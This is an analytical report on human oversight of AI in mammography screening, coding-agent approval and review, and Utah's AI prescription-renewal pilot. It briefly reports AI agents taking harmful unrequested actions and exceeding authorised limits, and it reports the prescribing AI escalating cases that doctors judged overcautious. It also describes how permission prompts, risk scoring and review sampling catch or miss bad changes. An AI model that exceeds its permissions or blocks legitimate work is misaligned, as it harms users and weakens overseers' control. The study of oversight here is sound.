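The AI could not recall or dismiss anyone by itself. In the 342 cases where the software failed to analyse a scan, the woman received the usual care. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) also checked the arrangement as a whole before the trial ended, by comparing the two groups among about the first 80,000 women. They let the trial continue because AI support had not reduced the number of cancers found.

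### More cancers from fewer readings

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so the best readers could not choose to read mainly one group's scans.

| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
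|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer (false positives) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It led to 83 more recalls, of which 76 found cancer and seven were false alarms. The 44% fall in workload is measured in readings, not hours, so the time saved may differ.

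The radiologists often overrode the AI. They recalled 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans had the additional flag and dismissed the flag for the other 400 or so. Recalling those women too would have increased the group's recalls by more than a third. Most of the dismissals were probably right, because only 82 women in the entire group had a cancer diagnosed before their next screening.

### Why later cancers matter most

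Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding one exposes a woman to surgery or radiotherapy without benefit. Doctors call this *overdiagnosis*. If a programme is judged only by the number of cancers it finds, overdiagnosis makes it look more successful.

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Radiologists may have overlooked it, or it may have grown quickly after the scan. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that these cancers are typically more aggressive and that their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening test works. The trial's designers therefore made interval cancers the main outcome, although this meant waiting two years after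 each woman's scan.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under double reading, this margin allowed a true rate of up to about 2.11 with AI.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found a ratio of 0.88 between the two interval-cancer rates, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. The result makes an increase of more than 18% unlikely, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers fell. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, but the difference of 11 cases is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. The interval cancers in the AI group also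 included fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

Gommers and colleagues also report that *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening detects, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The same percentages can be calculated from the table as 262 ÷ (262 + 93) and 338 ÷ (338 + 82). But sensitivity rises even if the additional cancers detected are harmless.

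The two kinds of cancer together total 420 cases in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the 65 additional cases were probably tumours that would have surfaced more than two years later or never. The AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings if AI found these tumours early, but not if it overdiagnosed them.

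The types of tumour suggest that early detection explains a good part of the difference. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive (they had grown into surrounding tissue), and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ*, confined to where they started, which carry a greater risk of overdiagnosis. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of the main in-situ type. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are much closer to what matters than agreement between a radiologist and a machine, but they are still a proxy for women's survival.

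### The German warning system

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. PRAIM kept both human readers. Vara's software labelled more than half of the scans "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious scans. The radiologist first read such a scan without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning and highlighted the suspicious area, and she had to decide whether to change her mind.

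Radiologists saw this warning 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. Researchers can't tell how many of the other 1,156 warnings were wrongly overridden until they have follow-up data on those women.

The radiologist commits to a first reading before the software shows a location, so the warning can't influence that reading. The "normal" label, however, appears before she starts and could affect how she reads the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled scans. They still found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 scans labelled normal in the AI group. Letting the software close those cases alone would have avoided more than 300,000 human readings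 but missed these cancers.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. These results resemble MASAI's but are weaker evidence, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan and women were not randomly assigned to groups.

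That choice depended on the AI's prediction. Some radiologists used the AI software to open the scans it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for examining suspicious images. The comparison group therefore had a disproportionate number of difficult scans. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

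Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, so more than half of the adjusted difference of 1.0 comes from the statistical correction. The unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4), and the correction reversed that result. The researchers' method held up under several tests. The 204 cancers found after warnings also amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which makes the adjusted difference in detection believable. But a correction can only account for differences the researchers know about, whereas random assignment also balances unknown ones.

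Some of the PRAIM researchers worked for Vara, and the study does not yet have results on interval cancers. In-situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers detected per 1,000 women, a much larger share than in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a more serious concern in PRAIM.

### When the AI is wrong

MASAI and PRAIM measured the combined effect of good and bad advice, while laboratory experiments isolate the effect of bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about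 80% and 20%.

The gap between those figures is larger than the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice probably raised the first figure in each pair. Even so, very experienced specialists often followed the machine's wrong advice despite having the correct image in front of them.

A later eye-tracking experiment is more relevant to the danger in screening. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the median radiologist's sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%, and the radiologists looked at those scans less closely. Experience may protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with only nine readers, false alarms about bulging blood vessels in the brain swayed inexperienced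 readers but not very experienced ones.

MASAI probably got good results despite these findings because its AI seldom missed cancers. When the AI did miss one and gave it a low score, only one radiologist had a chance to catch it. Suppose the AI flags 85 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists confirm 90% of those but catch only 39% of the 15 it misses. They would find about 82 cancers, compared with the 74 that double reading found in the trial. If a fault reduced the flagged cancers to 65, the same radiologists would find about 72, and the advantage would be gone. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that radiologists can work well with an accurate system and still fail to make up for its errors if it deteriorates.

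Dratsch suggests, in comments to RSNA, a radiology society, that people defer less to AI when they feel accountable for their own decisions. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of the opposite problem, "algorithmic aversion", where people reject the machine's information. A radiologist who ignored every warning in PRAIM would have avoided automation bias but missed cancers.

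### Does unaided skill decline?

The best-known evidence on whether relying on AI erodes a reviewer's own skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it in others. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

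The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have been busier or more tired in the later period. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had become less attentive when the AI was off. The result is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill in general.

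A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but afterwards they were not measurably better or worse than at the start.

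Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their study could have missed a modest effect, since some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the final phase. The study also counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas under a microscope.

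This question also affects how to interpret MASAI's results. Its radiologists alternated between the two groups, so the people doing ordinary double reading also used AI regularly. If using AI made them worse at reading without it, the comparison would overstate AI's benefit. The published figures allow a rough check. Sánchez reports 5.1 cancers per 1,000 under double reading among the first 80,033 women, and the double-reading rate for the whole trial was 5.0, which implies a rate of about 4.5 among the women who joined later. A fall of that size in so few women could easily be chance. There is therefore little sign that the radiologists' unaided performance collapsed, but the data can't exclude a smaller decline.

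### After the trial

MASAI's result applies to one version of one AI system, used on images from one manufacturer's machines in a country where radiologists recall unusually few women. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, and their software, machines and patients will change. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and replaced the underlying AI models three times, so the study's average covers several systems.

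The distribution of scores can also change in a new setting. The makers had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it. Since that score determines which scans get a second reader, a shift in the AI's scores changes how many scans get one, even if the policy stays the same.

A programme could detect such a shift quickly. Suppose it screens 1,000 women a week and an update reduces the share of scans scoring 10 from 7.2% to 5.4%. After two weeks, the difference would be about three standard errors. That would be a good reason to investigate or go back to double reading in the meantime, though it would not show that anyone had been harmed.

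Interval cancers are a more meaningful measure, but the results come much later. The same programme would expect about 80 of them from a year's screening. If the update increased the true number by a quarter, the additional 20 would be a little over two standard errors. Screening the women would take a year, and the last of them would complete their follow-up two years after that. By then, the vendor might have replaced the software several times.

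The programme therefore needs measures that become available at different times. Staff can immediately see the pattern of AI scores and the share of AI flags that radiologists dismiss. Biopsy results show within weeks or months how many recalled women have cancer. Before installing an update, staff can also test it on stored scans from women whose outcomes they already know. This would reveal many faults without putting any patient at risk, though old scans can't show how the software will handle images from a new machine.

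Rereading a random sample of scans would achieve less here than rechecking a random sample of rejected complaints would for an insurer, because missed cancers are so rare. If a second radiologist would have caught 20 more cancers among the roughly 49,000 scans that had a single reader in MASAI, a 5% sample would contain about one of them. It would be more productive to re-examine the earlier scans of women who developed interval cancers, mixed with normal scans so that the reviewers don't know which are which. If the cancer was visible, reviewers could then tell from the records whether the AI gave it a low score or a radiologist dismissed a high one, two failures that need different remedies.

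*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted reading, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Routine figures like these help a programme notice problems, but they can't replace a randomised trial for showing what the AI caused, because other things can change at the same time as the software.

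### What the FDA has proposed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Afterwards, it relies heavily on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Such reporting works better for an insulin pump that fails than for software that misses a tumour, since doctors may find the tumour two years later and the hospital may have no reason to suspect the software.

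In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance encouraging manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to plan how they would monitor performance after sale. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure these devices' performance in real use, including which measures and data sources work, how to detect a decline, what should trigger a response and how users' behaviour affects the results. Neither document imposed a binding duty. Users' behaviour matters because a screening programme's results can get worse if its radiologists start deferring to the software, even if the software hasn't changed.

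The FDA can also approve specified software updates in advance if the manufacturer explains how it will test them. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a vendor planned and documented. Advance approval avoids a new application for each update, but it makes monitoring more important because the FDA may not examine the updated version before it reaches patients.

The main practical obstacle is that no organisation holds all the data. The manufacturer may have the scores, the hospital has its radiologists' decisions, and a cancer registry records who became ill. MASAI's researchers were able to link Swedish screening records to a regional registry. But in the United States, a woman may have her mammogram at one hospital and her diagnosis at another, so the first hospital and the manufacturer may never learn that the screening missed her cancer.

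## Human approval of AI coding agents

A coding agent uses a language model to write and run code through many small actions, such as opening a file, editing it and running a command. It can produce changes much faster than anyone can read them. This gives software reviewers more to read, whereas AI support in the Swedish screening trial reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to read.

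Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that charges some customers tax twice. The developer can first check the work while the agent is doing it, by approving or refusing each action. The finished work becomes a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague can review before *merging* (accepting) it. Automated tests run the new code on cases with known answers. After release, engineers watch error logs and complaints, and can undo the change if something goes wrong.

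Each of these layers has gaps. A test catches the double tax only if someone thought to test for it. If the agent wrote the test, it may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Monitoring detects the error only after the shop has overcharged a customer.

### Permission for single actions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

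Anthropic studied how users' oversight habits change with experience in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), republished by The Greek Courier. The Decoder reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop").

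The data come from Anthropic and also fit other explanations. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. A turn without approvals can also contain many more actions. If an experienced user's turn has 20 actions and a new user's has five, the experienced user interrupts less often per action, once every 222 actions compared with once every 100 for the new user.

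Watching a coding agent also requires sustained attention. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to a summary on CFA UK's online forum.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Because most commands are safe, it is hard to tell from this rate whether users stop harmful ones. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

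Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published these results to justify making the automated check the default for most non-enterprise plans from 14 August 2026, and the announcement does not include how often the check blocks safe commands.

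Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. These rates are closer to an outcome measure, but an AI model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though they may often just want something different. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review actions in high-stakes changes to live systems. The shop's developer could likewise personally approve the plan and any irreversible action, such as deleting customer records, and leave routine commands to the automated check.

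### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to AI, after comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with their colleagues' output in the same month. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

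The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and review changed a lot.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were 310 afterwards. The number without a written comment from a reviewer quadrupled, from about 61 to about 245, while the number with one rose from about 39 to about 65. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and approve it without commenting, but the records can't show whether this happened.

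Careful review also became slower. Among merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth had previously taken more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because it sent fewer changes through careful review.

Despite all this, He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", and the revert rate fell slightly.

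### What the revert rate misses

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, and the revert rate is the share of pull requests that are reverts. The revert rate measures an outcome, because a revert usually means someone found a merged change bad enough to remove. The merge rate is a weaker measure of quality, because lenient reviewers merge almost any change.

But the revert rate counts only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. The shop's engineers might correct the double tax with a new pull request instead. A security flaw can go unnoticed in working code until an attacker finds it. Convoluted code can also do its job but make every later change take longer.

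Rapid growth can also hide faults that are slow to appear. Suppose 2% of a company's changes contain a fault that surfaces after six months and leads to a revert. If the company merged 1,000 changes six months ago and merges 2,000 this month, it will revert 20 changes this month, or 1% of the number it merges. That is half the revert rate it would have if it had not grown, although the code is no better.

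He and colleagues also found that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they may have been busier overall. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

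### Independent evidence on defects

Researchers outside the AI companies have looked for defects in open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) checked whether a later pull request corrected a merged one within 30 days. In the first half of 2025, this happened to 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a correction were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' work, so people didn't have to write those fixes but had another change to review.

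*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The two studies used different projects and different definitions of a defect, so both could be right. Both cover agents from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examines 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. A code analysis tool found mostly poor structure that makes the code harder to maintain, and fewer bugs, though these were often severe. This supports the view that merging is a poor measure of quality, but the study compares agents with each other, not with people. None of the three studies establishes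 how often agents introduce security flaws.

Human review is also limited in open source. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these pull requests approved faster than core members did, although they presumably knew the code less well.

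### Thirty-six changes a day

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on reviews and ten minutes on each change can check 36 changes.

| Changes submitted per day | Share she can read | Left unread |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 14 |
| 100 | 36% | 64 |
| 500 | 7.2% | 464 |

The company would need 14 such reviewers to read all 500 changes. If it requires one person to approve them all, she has 43 seconds for each. The company could then truthfully report that a human had approved every change, even though she did not have time to read them all.

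The alternative is to choose which changes she reads, for example by random sampling. Suppose 10 of the 500 changes would cause an incident such as an outage, and she recognises every faulty change she reads. If she read 36 changes at random, she would catch an average of 0.7 of the 10.

Sampling by risk works much better than random sampling if the company can predict which changes are dangerous. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a model that scores each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. In the paper's example of the model's performance, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. In a batch of 500, the model would flag 50 changes, including six of the 10 faulty ones. If the reviewer reads 36 of the 50, she would find about 4.3 faulty changes on average, six times as many as with random sampling.

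*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) explains that teams can also use a risk score to block a code change or require more tests. *DRS-OSS* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus, 2025) provides an open-source version.

However, nobody reads the other 450 changes, four of which are faulty. If the score stops working, perhaps because agents start to write code unlike anything in its training data, the reviewer will find fewer faults and may think the code has improved. Reviewing a random sample of low-risk changes guards against this mistake. If she reserved six of her 36 daily reviews for this sample, she would detect about 0.7 fewer faults a day.

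However, random checks give slow warnings about rare faults. In 20 working days she would read 120 low-risk changes and expect to find a fault in about one of them, or in 2.4 if the score had become useless. For faults that cause visible incidents, it is quicker to trace each incident back to the change that caused it and look up the change's score. Random checks are more valuable for faults that monitoring can't detect, such as dormant security flaws.

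### Changes that nobody reviews

Meta no longer requires human review for some code changes. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell. Meta's RADAR system merges a change without a human reviewer if it passes eligibility rules, a risk-score check, an AI review and automated tests. Changes from agents that follow standard instructions for a particular task qualify only if that task has caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Approved changes from agents wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

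RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the merged changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. These are Meta's own figures, and RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so the rates would probably have been low with human review too. Meta could measure what human review adds by randomly sending some eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

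Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, a staged reduction in review like the one in Utah's AI prescribing pilots. Adams and colleagues found no sign that safety worsened, but they report only overall incident and revert rates, so a problem among the newly eligible changes could go unnoticed.

### Testing whether people understand the code

Auditors can use sampling to test a team's understanding of its work as well as the code itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If the team couldn't explain it, it would have to stop developing that work until it could.

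Their audits would take place during development. In 2026, agents from several developers exceeded their authorised limits during testing or training, so checks that begin only at release can come too late.

Bodkin and colleagues expect developers to check AI-written work more carefully when they know an audit is possible, which is plausible but hasn't been shown. A developer's understanding of the code is also a proxy for its safety. A developer may be able to explain the shop's tax calculation and still have overlooked the double charge, though someone who can't explain it probably hasn't reviewed it properly.

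## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

In Utah, a state office decides which prescriptions can skip human review, much as Meta decides for itself which code changes can. The state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company. In exchange, the company accepts physician review, which shrinks in stages, and reports its results every month. Utah's first such agreement on prescription renewals is with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed provider has already written.

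A 2024 state law created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to make these temporary deals, called *regulatory mitigation agreements*, in any industry. The Office reports what it learns to the legislature.

### What the state waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on 23 and 24 October 2025, along with the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the rules for doctors and other professionals. The Division agreed that for twelve months it would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's AI renews a prescription by the agreed procedure. It also exempted the AI from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

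Under another waiver, the Division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Once physicians stop reviewing every renewal, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it.

All other laws still apply, including those on privacy and cybersecurity. Patients can still sue Doctronic if its AI harms them, and Doctronic must cover the state's losses from claims about the company's work. Utah can't waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA not intervening. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

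Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. This gives the Office much faster control over Doctronic than the Justice Department had over Meta.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has been taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, for two years to treat high blood pressure, and her prescription is running out. On Doctronic's website, she learns that she is dealing with an AI and that she can complain to the Office. She verifies her identity and uploads a photo of the bottle. Doctronic then checks her prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines.

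The AI asks the patient whether the medicine is working and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines that might interact with it. It also asks whether she has had the laboratory tests recommended for the drug. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine or change a dose, and it may renew only about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances.

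The AI must escalate the case to a physician licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient's answers suggest a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a physician.

Every month, Doctronic must tell the Office how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how many of these decisions physicians reviewed, and how often they agreed with the AI. The report also covers complaints and includes excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also report harm to patients, but only harm "of which [it] becomes aware". If the woman collapsed and went to hospital, the hospital might have no reason to contact Doctronic.

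### Three phases of review

Press accounts differ on when physician review starts to shrink. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement sets the threshold by number of patients, not prescriptions (Schedule B, part 3C).

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
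|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI's approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, after issue | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

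This difference affects safety. The permitted drugs fall into at least nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require physicians to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Under a rule of 250 in total, if 2% of those patients take a blood thinner, physicians would check only five blood thinner prescriptions before the AI could renew these drugs without prior approval. Even if none of the five patients came to harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be 45%.

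Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no thresholds. The state has since required Doctronic to show "consistent safety" in Phase One before it can move on, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement. That gives officials room to respond to unexpected problems, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the system is safe enough to move on.

None of the listed measures concerns health. The approval rate and the speed of renewal could improve if the AI asked fewer questions. Schedule B requires a yearly review of clinical outcomes in Phase Three, but the agreement initially lasted one year, so it would have to be extended for that review to take place.

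### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results that Utah's Department of Commerce published after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and considered the rest overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

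| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 considered it overcautious |

The physicians agreed with the AI on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or about 85%. By comparison, a system that approved every request would have agreed with them about 74% of the time, assuming they would have renewed the 87 prescriptions that the AI escalated unnecessarily.

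The table also shows that the AI was sometimes less cautious than the physicians. They saw a reason to pause in 258 cases. The AI escalated 193 of these but would have renewed the other 65, or a quarter. The Office commented that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, but a system can escalate too many simple cases and still miss some that need a doctor.

A patient whose case was missed in this sense would not necessarily have come to harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic used a published scale to rate the risk in disputed cases. The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

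TechTarget reports the results as percentages but doesn't give the number of cases. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cautions that the number was limited. If there were 250 requests, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the 91% figure and 11 for the 69% figure.

### What agreement leaves out

The AI's agreement with physicians is a proxy for patients' health. Suppose the woman on chlorthalidone feels well, but the drug has lowered her potassium to a level that could disturb her heart rhythm. She truthfully reports no side effects, and Surescripts shows the same dose as the bottle. If she also mistakenly reports that her blood tests are up to date, the AI recommends renewal. The physician agrees because he is reading the answers the AI collected, and the pilot would record a success.

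The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. A doctor paid by the company may hesitate to reject its product too often, and automation bias could have the same effect. The disagreements suggest that the physicians weren't approving everything, but not how many errors they missed. Planting requests with known problems would measure this.

According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for a discussion with the medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defence of the 85% figure, since no system can agree consistently with doctors who disagree among themselves. However, doctors who read the same incomplete information can agree and still be wrong.

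When a physician disagrees with the AI, the case gets a further review. If any of these cases are decided in the AI's favor, the agreement rate will be higher after the review than before it. For example, if a second reviewer sided with the AI in four out of five disputed cases, agreement would rise from 85% to 97%. Cases in which the AI and the first physician made the same mistake would still count as agreement.

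Doctronic had claimed much better agreement before the pilot. Its proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. The top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases, but different illnesses often call for the same treatment. The 99.2% figure was weak evidence for using the AI to renew prescriptions, which the study did not test. Choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone can safely stay on a heart drug.

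### Harms too rare for 250 patients

In an update about three months after the launch, the Office said it had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Even if all 250 patients in Phase One avoid serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 1.2% under the 3/*n* rule from the driverless-taxi studies. That bound applies to the AI working with a physician who can stop a bad renewal, so it provides little evidence about the AI alone. Phase Two tests the AI more directly, because the medicine goes out before the review. If none of its 1,000 patients came to serious harm, the bound would be 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300 serious injuries if Doctronic later served 100,000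 people. These figures assume that Doctronic hears about every injury.

Phase One also can't show much benefit, because every patient still waits for a physician. The Office acknowledged in its update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about features such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

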